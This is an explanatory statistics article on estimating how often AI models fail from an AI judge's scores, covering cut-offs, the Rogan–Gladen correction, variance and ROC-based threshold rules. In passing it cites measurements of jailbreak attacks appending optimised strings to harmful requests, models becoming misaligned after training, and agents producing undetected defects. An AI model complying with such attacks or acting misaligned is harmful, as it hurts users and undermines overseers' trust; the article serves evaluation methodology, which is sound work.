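# Estimating failure rates from an AI judge's continuous scores instead of its yes/no verdicts

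## Judge scores, verdicts and the failure rate

An AI judge is a language model that grades the outputs of another model. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers and researchers use AI judges to estimate how often a model fails, for example by carrying out a harmful request or deceiving a user. The judge commonly returns a number, such as a rating from 1 to 5 or a probability that the output is bad. Most evaluations count every output beyond a cut-off as a failure and report the share of failures. Health authorities have faced the same problem for decades when they use blood tests to estimate what share of a population has a disease, because a cut-off turns each reading into "positive" or "negative". The rate can also be estimated from the readings or scores themselves, without a cut-off, and researchers have studied this approach in both serology (the study of antibodies in blood)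 and machine learning.

The estimated failure rate can depend heavily on the cut-off. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measures the attack success rate, a type of failure rate, on 1,040 responses from two Llama models under an automated attack that appends a machine-optimised string to a harmful request. One judge, built on GPT-4o, rated each response for harm from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is 4.6% if a rating of 3 or more counts as a success, but 1.3% if only a 5 counts, which is the convention in some studies. Raising the cut-off from 3 to 5 also lowers agreement with the human labels from 0.65 to 0.31 (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A second judge scored from 0 to 10 and gave rates between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cut-off, because its scores clustered at the two ends of the scale.

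A steady rate can still be wrong. The human labels include 48 successes, or 4.6%. At its default cut-off, the 0–10 judge missed 7 of these and wrongly counted 24 others. The 1–5 judge at a cut-off of 3 matches the human rate exactly, but partly by luck, because it missed 16 successes and wrongly counted 16 others. The human labels came from a single annotator, and another might have judged "harmful" differently.

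Research on misaligned behaviour has the same problem. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in that field, re-analysed answers from a model after training on legal data. A judge had scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and low scores counted as misaligned. The misalignment rate was 26.87% or 42.00% depending only on whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned, so about 15% of the answers must have scored exactly 30. Replacing the judge's most likely score with the probability-weighted average of its possible scores gave a rate of 32.71% under either rule, but averaging doesn't explain why the threshold should be 30.

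Comparisons between models depend less on the cut-off than the failure rates themselves do, but the size of a difference can still change. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five cut-offs from 20 to 40 to its alignment scores without running the judge again. Across 75 matched training runs, the direction of the effect agreed more than 96% of the time at every cut-off. The average effect grew from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points as the cut-off rose, because the training mostly removed answers that had scored between 20 and 40.

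AI developers also apply cutoffs to judge scores. Anthropic's open-source tool Bloom generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour and has a judge score each resulting conversation out of 10. Its headline "elicitation rate" is the share of conversations scoring 7 or more. Anthropic compared candidate judges with human scores on 40 transcripts, and the best had a rank correlation of 0.86. Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ordering of transcripts matches the human ordering, but not how many of the conversations scoring 7 or more a person would call failures.

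### The estimation problem

The failure rate q is the true share of a model's outputs that fail, as a human expert would label them. We estimate it from two sets of data. The target set is large, often thousands of outputs, and has only judge scores. The labelled set is small, and every output in it has both a judge score and a human label. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets up the problem in nearly these terms, as do Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The goal is one number for the whole target set, so we don't need to know which outputs failed, and errors on individual outputs do no harm if we know how often they happen.

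Neither the labelled set nor the target set is enough alone. If the failure rate q is 5%, a labelled set of 200 contains about ten failures. An estimate from those labels has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a result anywhere from 2% to 8% would be unsurprising. The target set is large enough, but as Chen and colleagues point out, its raw judge labels give a biased estimate.

We can check each method on an invented example where the truth is known. Suppose there are N = 10,000 outputs and q = 5%, so 500 are failures and 9,500 are not. A higher judge score S means a worse output. Scores where high means good, like the alignment scores above, only need their sign reversed. S is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both classes, with mean 0 for non-failures and mean 2 for failures. We call these class-conditional score distributions f0 for non-failures and f1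 for failures. *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2021) uses the same two-normal model in its numerical examples. Real judge scores are rarely this smooth, but the model makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

### Verdicts and their error rates

A verdict is the yes/no label that comes from comparing S with a cut-off t: "failure" if S is above t, "no failure" otherwise. Two rates describe how good the verdict is. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the verdict flags. Specificity is the share of non-failures that it leaves unflagged, and one minus specificity is the false-positive rate. Youden's J combines them:

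J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = sensitivity − false-positive rate

J is 1 for a perfect verdict and 0 for one that flags failures and non-failures at the same rate, as a coin toss would.

All of these depend on t. In the running example, moving the cut-off from 0 to 3 gives the following.

| Cut-off t | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | J | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.977 | 0.500 | 0.477 | 52.4% |
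| 1 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.683 | 19.3% |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.023 | 0.477 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 0.157 | 0.9% |

Every row uses the same outputs and scores, with a true failure rate of 5%. The estimate at t = 2 is close to that rate only because 250 missed failures almost cancel 216 false alarms.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible cut-off t. It starts at (0, 0), where t is so high that nothing is flagged. As t falls, the curve rises through the points in the table to (1, 1), where everything is flagged. The diagonal between those two points is the line of chance, and J is the curve's height above it at a given t. The area under the curve, here 0.92, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failure. Unlike sensitivity, specificity and J, the area does not depend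 on the cut-off.

### Correcting the flagged share

The share of outputs that the verdict flags has two sources, true failures that it catches and non-failures that it flags by mistake. Failures make up a fraction q of the outputs and non-failures the remaining 1 − q, so

flagged share = q · sensitivity + (1 − q) · (1 − specificity)

The two kinds of error cancel only when q · (1 − sensitivity) equals (1 − q) · (false-positive rate). The flagged share is too high when q is below that value and too low when q is above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) works this out for AI judges, in terms of accuracy rather than failure. In the attack study, the 1–5 judge, cut at 3, has a sensitivity of 32/48, or 0.667, and a false-positive rate of 16/992, or 0.016. Its errors therefore cancel only at a true rate of 4.6%, which happens to match the rate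 in the human labels. If those error rates held and 20% of the responses were harmful, the judge would flag 14.6%. If 1% were harmful, it would flag 2.3%.

Getting q back takes a little algebra. Multiply out the right-hand side and collect the terms in q:

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + q · (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Subtract the false-positive rate from both sides, then divide by J:

q = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / J

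This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. It comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

At t = 1 in the running example, the verdict flags 421 of the 500 failures and 1,507 of the 9,500 non-failures, which is 1,928 outputs, or 19.3%. Reporting that figure would overstate the failure rate almost fourfold. The correction subtracts the false-positive rate (0.1928 − 0.1587 = 0.0341) and divides by J (0.0341 / 0.6827 = 0.050), which recovers the true rate of 5%. The other three rows of the table also correct to 5%, since the identity holds at any cut-off where J is not zero. The choice of t would not affect the estimate if the error rates were exact and the target set were very large, but with finite data it changes the variance, often by a lot.

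In practice the sensitivity and specificity are unknown, so Lee and colleagues estimate them from the labelled set, by counting how many of the human-labelled failures the verdict flags and how many of the non-failures it doesn't. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points, using GPT-5.4 to sort 65,704 pairs of comments into similar and not similar. On 164 pairs with reference labels, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.871, a specificity of 0.968 and a J of 0.84. With those rates, a flagged share of 10% would correct to about 8%. The paper also states its main assumption, which is that the error rates on the 164 pairs hold across all 65,704.

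The identity can also convert a true failure rate into a flagged share. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) starts from the highest failure rate a developer will accept and computes the corresponding flagged share. In the running example at t = 1, a limit of 5% true failures becomes a limit of 19.3% flagged outputs. The developer can then test whether the model is safe enough using the flagged share, for which data are plentiful.

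When J is 0, the formula divides by zero, and the flagged share doesn't depend on q. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the corrected estimate is also unstable when J is small, and some of the judges in his case study had a J below 0.2 on biology questions. The estimate is negative whenever the flagged share is lower than the false-positive rate, which sampling noise can easily cause when failures are rare. The study of AI reviewers sets the estimate to zero for any flagged share below its false-positive rate of 0.032.

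*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a more extreme case, from an automated quality check on AI agents that handle customers' transactions. In one batch the check flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the flagged share is zero, the correction's numerator is zero or negative whatever the specificity, so the corrected estimate is no defects. Better labels would not have helped, because no formula can recover the defects from verdicts that are all "fine". If the judge also gives a score, the defective outputs may still have scored higher than the others without reaching the threshold, which is one practical reason to look at the scores before they are turned into verdicts.

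### The same identity for the whole score

The reasoning behind the flagged share applies to every score, not just to the two sides of a cut-off. Outputs with a score near s are partly failures and partly non-failures, in proportions that q sets. If f is the distribution of scores over the whole target set, then

f(s) = q · f1(s) + (1 − q) · f0(s)

Statisticians call f a mixture of f1 and f0, with q as the mixing weight. The target set provides an estimate of f and the labelled set provides estimates of f1 and f0, so q is the only unknown. For a judge that rates from 1 to 5, the equation holds for each rating, with shares in place of densities.

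Yes/no verdicts reduce the mixture to two bins, split at t. Summing both sides over all scores above t gives the equation that Rogan and Gladen inverted. The left side becomes the flagged share. On the right, f1 sums to the sensitivity (the share of failures above t) and f0 sums to the false-positive rate (the share of non-failures above t). Summing over the scores below t adds no information, because the shares above and below must sum to one. Verdicts therefore give one equation for the one unknown, q, while five ratings give four independent equations and a continuous score gives arbitrarily many. If f1 and f0 are right, all of these equations must agree on q, so they can be combined to estimate it. A clear disagreement among them is a sign that f1 or f0 is wrong for the target set. A single equation offers no such check, because almost any flagged share will fit some value of q.

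The two-bin version discards how far each score is from the cut-off. In the running example, a score of 1.2 is about 1.5 times as likely among failures as among non-failures, and a score of 4 is about 400 times as likely. With q at 5%, an output that scores 1.2 has a 7% chance of being a failure and one that scores 4 has a 95% chance, but a cut-off of 1 flags both and counts them the same. These percentages are values of the calibrated probability η(s), the true failure rate among outputs that received score s. From the mixture, η(s) = q · f1(s) / f(s). The average of η(s) over the whole target set is exactly q, so a good estimate of η can also be used to estimate the failure rate.

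Researchers disagree about which of these forms to use. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) names two methods as the state of the art in machine learning for updating class shares on new data. One corrects the shares using a table of the classifier's errors, as Rogan and Gladen did for two classes, and the other fits the shares by maximum likelihood. Lee and colleagues and *Noisy but Valid* would estimate the failure rate from verdicts and correct it using the verdict's error rates on the labelled set, so the user must also choose a good cut-off. Tasche would drop the cut-off, model f1 and f0, and look for the q that best fits the scores in the target set, as would Bouman, Riou and colleagues (2021) in *Estimating the cumulative incidence of SARS-CoV-2 with imperfect serological tests*. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, would use the labelled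 outputs to learn to predict the true outcome from each score, then average the predictions over the target set.

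## How the cut-off changes the variance of a corrected failure rate

With exact error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction is right on average at any cut-off. The case for using verdicts therefore depends on the variance of the corrected estimate, which the cut-off strongly affects. The cut-off that best separates failures from non-failures is often a poor one for estimating the failure rate.

### Known error rates

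Suppose an evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. The only random quantity left in the correction is the flagged share, whose expected value is Q. Among n independent target outputs it has variance Q(1 − Q)/n, like any proportion. Subtracting the false-positive rate, a constant, doesn't change the variance, and dividing by J divides it by J²:

variance = Q(1 − Q) / (n · J²)

Rogan and Gladen gave this formula in 1978, according to *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026). In the running example, with n = 10,000 and a cut-off of 1, Q is 19.3% with a standard error of 0.39 percentage points. Dividing that standard error by J = 0.683 gives 0.58 points for the corrected failure rate, whose true value is 5%.

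Raising the cut-off makes the flagged share fluctuate less, because fewer outputs score above it. But J falls once the cut-off passes t = 1, and dividing by a smaller J magnifies the remaining fluctuation. At t = 2, the flagged share has a standard error of 0.21 points and J is 0.477, so the corrected rate has a standard error of 0.44 points, lower than at t = 1. At t = 3, J is only 0.157, and the corrected rate's standard error rises to 0.61 points.

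In *Minimizing Uncertainty in Prevalence Estimates*, Patrone and Kearsley (2022) minimise this variance and prove that it goes to infinity as Q approaches 0 or 1. The reason is easiest to see when the cut-off is strict and Q is near 0. Flagged failures are a subset of flagged outputs, so the sensitivity can't exceed Q/q, and J can't exceed the sensitivity. As Q shrinks, J² must shrink at least as fast as Q², while the numerator shrinks only as fast as Q, so the variance grows without limit. The best choice therefore lies somewhere between the extremes. Patrone and Kearsley allow any set of scores to count as "flagged", not just those above a cut-off. In the running example the ratio of f1 to f0 rises steadily with the score, so their best set is everything above one cut-off, near t = 2.

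### Why the best cut-off maximises φ

There is a more intuitive way to write the same variance. Code the verdict and the true label as 0 or 1, and let φ be the correlation between them. Their covariance is the share of outputs that are both flagged and failures, minus the product of the two separate shares:

covariance = q · sensitivity − q · Q = q(1 − q) · J

The last step follows from substituting Q = q · sensitivity + (1 − q) · (false-positive rate). Dividing by the two standard deviations and squaring gives

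φ² = J² · q(1 − q) / [Q(1 − Q)]

and so

variance = Q(1 − Q) / (n · J²) = q(1 − q) / (n · φ²)

If humans had labelled all n outputs, the variance would be q(1 − q)/n. The corrected rate from n verdicts has the same variance as a rate from nφ² human labels. For 10,000 outputs, that is about 1,420 labels at a cut-off of t = 1, where φ is 0.377, and about 2,430 at t = 2, where φ is 0.493.

Since q and n don't depend on the cut-off, the best cut-off is the one with the highest φ. This differs from the one with the highest J because φ also depends on Q(1 − Q), the noise in the flagged share. When failures are rare, most flags at a loose cut-off come from non-failures, and a stricter cut-off removes enough of this noise to make up for some loss of J.

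*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends J instead, both for choosing between judges and for setting a judge's threshold. The difference between two models' flagged shares is J times the difference between their true failure rates, so a higher J preserves more of the true difference. But the cut-off also affects the noise in the flagged shares. For two models with similar failure rates, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to J / √(Q(1 − Q)), and so to φ.

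In one example from Collot and colleagues, the judge with the higher J gives a corrected failure rate with more variance. The example has 1,000 outputs, 20% of them failures. Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975, and Judge B has a sensitivity of 0.20 and a specificity of 1. J is 0.225 for A and 0.20 for B, so they prefer A. But A flags 7% of outputs and B flags 4%, so Q(1 − Q)/J² is 1.29 for A and 0.96 for B. The variance is therefore 25% lower with B. In their other example, with 8.3% failures, the judge with the higher J gives the lower variance, but only by about 2%.

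Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated comparisons. In 75% of them, J picked the judge that ranked the models best, compared with 62% for F1 and 68% for accuracy. The simulations did not test φ, and they drew the models' failure rates evenly from 1% to 50%, so few models had low failure rates.

They object to measures like φ because these depend on how common failures are, so the same judge gets different scores on different data. The variance also depends on how common failures are, which is why φ tracks it. Finding the best cut-off therefore requires a rough idea of q, the quantity to be estimated. Patrone and Kearsley suggest guessing q, choosing a cut-off, estimating q and then updating the cut-off. They expect this to give reasonable estimates, though it will probably never converge in a strict mathematical sense.

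Other papers give a smaller variance because they estimate a slightly different quantity. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) holds the true labels of the target outputs fixed, so its formula measures the error around the failure rate of those particular outputs. The formula above also includes the random variation in which outputs the model produced, which adds exactly q(1 − q)/n to the variance. In the running example, the standard error at t = 2 is 0.38 points by their formula and 0.44 by the one above. The added term is the same at every cut-off, so both formulas give the lowest variance at the same cut-off.

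### Error rates estimated from labelled outputs

When the sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a labelled set, errors in them carry over into the corrected rate. Differentiating the correction shows that the corrected rate is too low by (1 − q)/J points if the estimated false-positive rate is one percentage point too high, and by q/J points if the estimated sensitivity is one point too high. At t = 1 in the running example, these errors are 1.39 and 0.07 points.

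Write Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, and suppose the labelled set has m1 failures and m0 non-failures. Each error rate is a proportion with its own binomial variance. The three samples are separate, so their contributions add:

variance = [Q(1 − Q)/n + q² · Se(1 − Se)/m1 + (1 − q)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m0] / J²

Lee and colleagues use this formula for AI judges, and Rosin, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence*, use it for antibody surveys. The term Q(1 − Q)/n is the noise from the target set, which can be reduced at little cost by having the judge score more outputs. The term with m1 is the noise in the measured sensitivity. It is weighted by q² because sensitivity only matters for failures. The term with m0 is the noise in the measured false-positive rate. It is weighted by (1 − q)² because that rate only matters for the other outputs.

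When failures are rare, the false-positive term usually dominates. At q = 5% its weight is 361 times that of the sensitivity term, so having four times as many labelled non-failures as failures offsets very little of the difference. In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A validation study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 true cases and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 people without HIV. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About 80% of the variance comes from the 32 people without HIV and almost none from the 221 true cases.

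The table below applies both formulas to the running example, with 10,000 target outputs and a true failure rate of 5%. The last column is based on 100 labelled failures and 400 labelled non-failures. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Cut-off t | J | φ | Share flagged | Standard error, error rates known | Standard error, error rates estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.377 | 19.3% | 0.58 | 2.62 |
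| 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.458 | 9.8% | 0.48 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 0.477 | 0.493 | 4.7% | 0.44 | 1.63 |
| 2.5 | 0.302 | 0.456 | 2.1% | 0.48 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 0.157 | 0.359 | 0.9% | 0.61 | 1.72 |

J is highest at t = 1, but that cut-off gives the highest variance in the table when the error rates are estimated, and the second highest, after t = 3, when they are known. Estimating the error rates also moves the best cut-off up from about 2 to about 2.5. The false-positive term makes up 94% of the variance at t = 1, 82% at t = 2 and 65% at t = 2.5. A stricter cut-off reduces this term because the estimated false-positive rate varies less when false positives are rarer. The labelled set would need about 1,140 non-failures instead of 400 for t = 1 to match the precision of t = 2.

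More target outputs would help very little. At t = 2, scoring a million outputs instead of 10,000 would reduce the standard error only from 1.63 to 1.57 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labelled set. The study of AI reviewers has the same limit. Its false-positive rate of 3.2% is based on only 94 labelled pairs and has a standard error of 1.8 points, which contributes about 2 points of uncertainty to each corrected rate, however many pairs the judge sorts.

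False positives become a bigger problem as failures become rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that uses a language model to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks the rules. If 0.1% of views are violations and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the flags are false. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about 100,000 labelled non-violations. Pinterest therefore sizes its validation sets by the number of non-violations. It normally reports the uncorrected share, and corrects it when the false-positive rate reaches roughly a tenth of the measured share or when the model disagrees too much with human labels.

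If labels are scarce, evaluators can also choose how to split them between failures and non-failures. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set, for example ten of each, to find the split that gives the shortest interval. In the running example with 500 labels, the best split at t = 1 is about 25 failures and 475 non-failures, which lowers the standard error from 2.62 to 2.46 points. Every stricter cut-off in the table has a lower standard error even with the original split, so the cut-off matters more than the split in this example.

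Choosing the split also assumes that evaluators can find as many failures as they want. Researchers who validate antibody tests can use blood from confirmed patients and blood drawn before the pandemic. An AI developer usually has to label an output to find out whether it failed, so at a failure rate of 5%, finding 100 failures takes about 2,000 random labels. Labelling only high-scoring outputs would find failures faster but would overstate the sensitivity. Dobi and colleagues avoid that bias by sampling risky items more often and weighting each sampled item by the inverse of its known chance of selection.

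If the labelled set is a random sample of the target outputs, the share of labelled outputs that failed estimates the failure rate without a judge. When both estimates use the same random labels and the target set is so large that its own noise is negligible, the corrected estimate has (1/φ² − 1) times the variance of this share, so it is more precise only if φ is above 0.71. In the running example the highest φ is 0.493, which gives the correction about three times the variance. With 500 random labels, the standard error is 0.97 points for the share and at least 1.72 points for the corrected verdicts at t = 2. Chen and colleagues also found that methods built on random labels were more precise than the correction. The correction's advantage is that its labels can come from other data, such as an earlier model's outputs, as long as the error rates carry over.

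### When failures are common

The advantage of a strict cut-off depends on failures being rare. With q = 50% and everything else unchanged, the results are very different.

| Cut-off t | φ | Share flagged | Standard error, error rates known | Standard error, error rates estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.683 | 50.0% | 0.73 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.644 | 37.9% | 0.78 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 0.543 | 26.1% | 0.92 | 5.38 |
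| 2.5 | 0.415 | 15.7% | 1.20 | 7.76 |
| 3 | 0.290 | 8.0% | 1.72 | 11.75 |

The best cut-off in the table is now t = 1. When the flagged share is near 50%, Q(1 − Q) hardly changes with the cut-off, so a stricter cut-off lowers J without reducing Q(1 − Q) enough to compensate. At t = 1 the flagged share is exactly 50%, and φ equals J.

The sensitivity term also matters much more than before, because q² and (1 − q)² are equal and there are only 100 labelled failures. A cut-off of 2 puts the sensitivity at 50%, where the variance of an estimated proportion is largest. Looser cut-offs reduce this variance by moving the sensitivity closer to 1, and t = 0.5 gives a standard error of 2.83 points, slightly lower than at t = 1. With 250 labels of each kind, t = 1 would again give the lowest standard error.

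A cut-off that suits one model can therefore be a bad choice for another. If an evaluator sets t = 2.5 for a model that fails 5% of the time and keeps it for a model that fails half the time, the standard error for the second model would be 7.8 points, compared with 3.1 at t = 1. Rules for choosing a cut-off from the ROC curve differ mainly in how they handle this dependence on q.

### The limits of a strict cut-off

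The formula makes t = 2.5 look best when failures are rare, but it assumes that the estimated error rates are roughly normally distributed around their true values. At t = 2.5 the true false-positive rate is 0.62%, so 400 labelled non-failures contain about 2.5 false positives on average, and about one labelled set in twelve contains none. If the true failure rate is 5% and the flagged share is at its expected 2.1%, a labelled set with no false positives gives a corrected failure rate of 6.9%, and one with five gives 3.0%.

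At t = 3 the problem is worse. The expected number of false positives is 0.5, and 58% of labelled sets would contain none. An evaluator who finds none and puts a specificity of 1 into the formula gets zero for the false-positive term, which is actually 42% of the variance. Finding no false positives in 400 is also compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 0.75%. With the expected flagged share of 0.9% and the true sensitivity, the corrected failure rate is 5.8% if the false-positive rate is zero and 1.1% if it is 0.75%.

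*Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* (2024) also found, in simulations that estimated the cut-off from the data, that corrected prevalence estimates varied more when the target specificity was 99.5% than when it was 95%, especially with small samples. In one scenario with a true prevalence of 5%, a cut-off read directly from the data gave a typical error of 3.3 percentage points with 50 samples and 2.1 points with 200.

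Small counts also make the usual confidence interval, which runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, less reliable. Rosin and colleagues warn that its coverage can be erratic for a single proportion. Lee and colleagues adjust the interval by adding one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, so that 0 false positives in 400 becomes 1 in 402, or 0.25%. The interval then includes some uncertainty about the specificity, but the protection is rough because the adjusted rate is nearly twice the true 0.13% at t = 3.

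Resampling has a similar weakness. The AI-reviewer study built its intervals by repeatedly drawing the sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions centred on the observed values. The judge made 3 false positives on 94 pairs, so about one draw in twenty has none. If the judge had made none, every draw would have had a specificity of exactly 1, and the interval would have left out the uncertainty in specificity.

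A low J also increases the variance of the corrected rate. Across the maths and biology questions in Fiedler's case study, J ranged from 0.094 to 0.671. For the same noise in the numerator, the variance at the lowest J is about 50 times the variance at the highest. The 95% interval for the lowest J ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge in that case may be no better than chance, which would make the correction meaningless.

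High variance can also make a corrected rate negative. Bouman and colleagues simulated surveys of 10,000 people with true infection rates of 1%, 4% and 8%, and compared a high-specificity cut-off with one that maximised J. The corrected estimates were right on average, but some were negative when infections were rare or the test was weak. Replacing negative estimates with zero makes the results look sensible, but the average of many such estimates would be too high, because the replacement raises the lowest estimates and leaves the high ones unchanged.

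In the running example, a cut-off of t = 3 would flag nothing in about 40% of batches of 100 outputs. Q(1 − Q) is then zero, so the first variance formula gives a standard error of zero, and an evaluator who relied on the formula would report a failure rate of 0% with complete certainty.

The quality check in *Catching One in Five* flagged nothing in a batch of 100 conversations with 23 confirmed defects. Zero flags in 100 is compatible with a true flagged share of up to 3.7%. If the check had a sensitivity of 0.2 and made no false positives, a flagged share of 3.7% would correspond to a defect rate of 18%. But the check caught none of the 23 defects, so its sensitivity could be close to zero, and then the zero flags put no upper limit on the defect rate. When a check does flag something, the correction can give a rough estimate. *Catching One in Five* calculates that if a check with a sensitivity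 of about 0.2 flagged 10% of conversations, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the check's exact sensitivity and specificity. This range is only illustrative, because nobody had measured the specificity, and the sensitivity came from recurring patterns of defects instead of individual conversations.

In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125 (57%), but the check failed none because of how it was designed. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and it ignored the judge's quality ratings. Counting every note as a flag would have given a nonzero flagged share, but to correct that share, the developers would still have needed human labels to find out how many notes were false alarms.

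## Choosing the cut-off from the ROC curve

Each cut-off is a point on the ROC curve, so a rule for choosing a cut-off also chooses a point. The rules are easy to compare by the slope of the curve at that point. Lowering the cut-off slightly from t flags a few more failures, in proportion to f1(t), and a few more non-failures, in proportion to f0(t). The slope is therefore f1(t)/f0(t), the likelihood ratio. In the running example it equals e^(2t − 2), which is 1 at a cut-off of 1, 7.4 at a cut-off of 2 and 55 at a cut-off of 3.

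### The common rules

The best-known rule picks the cut-off with the highest Youden's J, which is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal. The diagonal has a slope of 1, so lowering the cut-off raises J while the curve is steeper than that and reduces J once the curve is flatter. J is therefore highest where the slope is 1 and f1 equals f0.

Machine-learning researchers call this rule MAX. Forman, a researcher at HP, proposed it and several other rules while tracking how common different customer-support problems were. Moreo, Esuli and Sebastiani (2021), whose software library *QuaPy* includes these rules, explain that Forman looked for cut-offs that keep J well away from zero because the correction divides by J.

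Forman's rule X takes the cut-off where the false-positive rate equals the miss rate (one minus the sensitivity). This is where the ROC curve crosses the line from the top left corner to the bottom right. X and MAX agree when f1 and f0 are mirror images, as in the running example, where both give t = 1. If the failures' scores had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, X would give 0.67 and MAX would give 1.24.

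A third rule, T50, sets the cut-off at the median score among failures, where the sensitivity is one half. In the running example, this gives t = 2. Evaluators can also fix the specificity in advance, for example at 95% or 99%, and accept whatever sensitivity results. *Impact of methodological assumptions and covariates on the cutoff estimation in ROC analysis* (Ghosal, 2024) lists three more rules from medicine: the point closest to the top left corner, the point with the highest product of sensitivity and specificity, and the point where both are as close as possible to the area under the curve. In the running example, all three also give t = 1.

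None of these rules uses the failure rate, but a rule based on the cost of errors does. de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues (2026), in *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection*, show that the total cost is lowest where

slope = (cost of a false alarm × share of non-failures) / (cost of a miss × share of failures)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and 5% of outputs fail, the slope should be 19, which gives t = 2.47, the cut-off with the fewest wrong verdicts. The J rule sets the slope to 1, so at a 5% failure rate it treats one miss as being as bad as 19 false alarms. In *On the information hidden in a classifier distribution*, Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and colleagues (2021) estimated that 19.8% of men aged 54 to 59 had prostate cancer, and chose a cut-off for a blood test by treating one miss as being as bad as four false alarms. Their cut-off also maximised J, as expected,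 because 80.2/19.8 is about 4, which makes the slope about 1.

The table applies the rules to the running example, with a 5% failure rate and 10,000 target outputs. The last column again assumes 100 labelled failures and 400 labelled non-failures. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Rule | t | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Slope | Standard error, error rates known | Standard error, error rates estimated |
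|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest J (MAX), X | 1.00 | 0.159 | 0.841 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 2.62 |
| 95% specificity | 1.64 | 0.050 | 0.639 | 3.6 | 0.46 | 1.86 |
| T50 | 2.00 | 0.023 | 0.500 | 7.4 | 0.44 | 1.63 |
| Lowest variance | 2.01 | 0.022 | 0.497 | 7.5 | 0.44 | 1.63 |
| 99% specificity | 2.33 | 0.010 | 0.372 | 14.2 | 0.46 | 1.54 |
| Fewest wrong verdicts | 2.47 | 0.007 | 0.318 | 19.0 | 0.47 | 1.53 |

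T50 nearly matches the lowest-variance cut-off here only by coincidence. It stays at 2 whatever the failure rate, while the lowest-variance cut-off falls from about 2.5 when 1% of outputs fail to 1.5 at 20% and 1 at 50%.

Jerome Friedman proposed flagging an output when its calibrated probability is above the failure rate in the labelled set. Firat (2016), in *Unified Framework for Quantification*, describes this as the threshold that minimises the variance of the estimate. But Tasche (2024), in *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation*, points out that Friedman maximised only the denominator of the correction, J. The calibrated probability is above the failure rate exactly when f1 is above f0, so Friedman's cut-off is the same as MAX.

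### The cut-off with the lowest variance

When the error rates are known, the lowest-variance cut-off is the one with the highest φ, the correlation between verdict and true label. There is a simple condition for finding it. Let A be the failure rate among outputs above the cut-off and B the failure rate among those below. A verdict in effect replaces each output's calibrated probability η with A or B. The variance of η across the target outputs then splits into two parts:

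variance of η = Q(1 − Q)(A − B)² + average squared distance of η from A or B

The left side doesn't depend on the cut-off. Since A − B = q(1 − q)J / [Q(1 − Q)], the first term on the right equals φ² · q(1 − q). The cut-off with the highest φ therefore leaves η closest to A or B on average.

Now take an output exactly at the cut-off. If the verdict flags it, its squared distance is (A − η)², and if not, (η − B)². At the best cut-off neither choice is better, so

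η(t) = (A + B) / 2

The best cut-off is where the calibrated probability η is midway between the failure rates on the two sides. In the running example at t = 2, 54% of the flagged outputs are failures, compared with 3% of the others. The midpoint is 28%, which is also η for an output that scores 2. The J rule puts the cut-off where η equals the overall failure rate q, here 5%, and the rule that minimizes wrong verdicts puts it where η is 50%.

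A single cut-off is not always the best way to divide the scores. Patrone and Kearsley allow any set of scores to count as flagged, and prove that the best set contains the scores whose likelihood ratio is above some level. They first fix the flagged share Q. Since Q = q · J + false-positive rate, the set with the highest J is then the one with the fewest non-failures. They build this set by adding scores in order of likelihood ratio, highest first, until it reaches the required share. Any other set with the same flagged share replaces some of these scores with ones that have a lower ratio, and so contains more non-failures. They then have only Q left to optimise.

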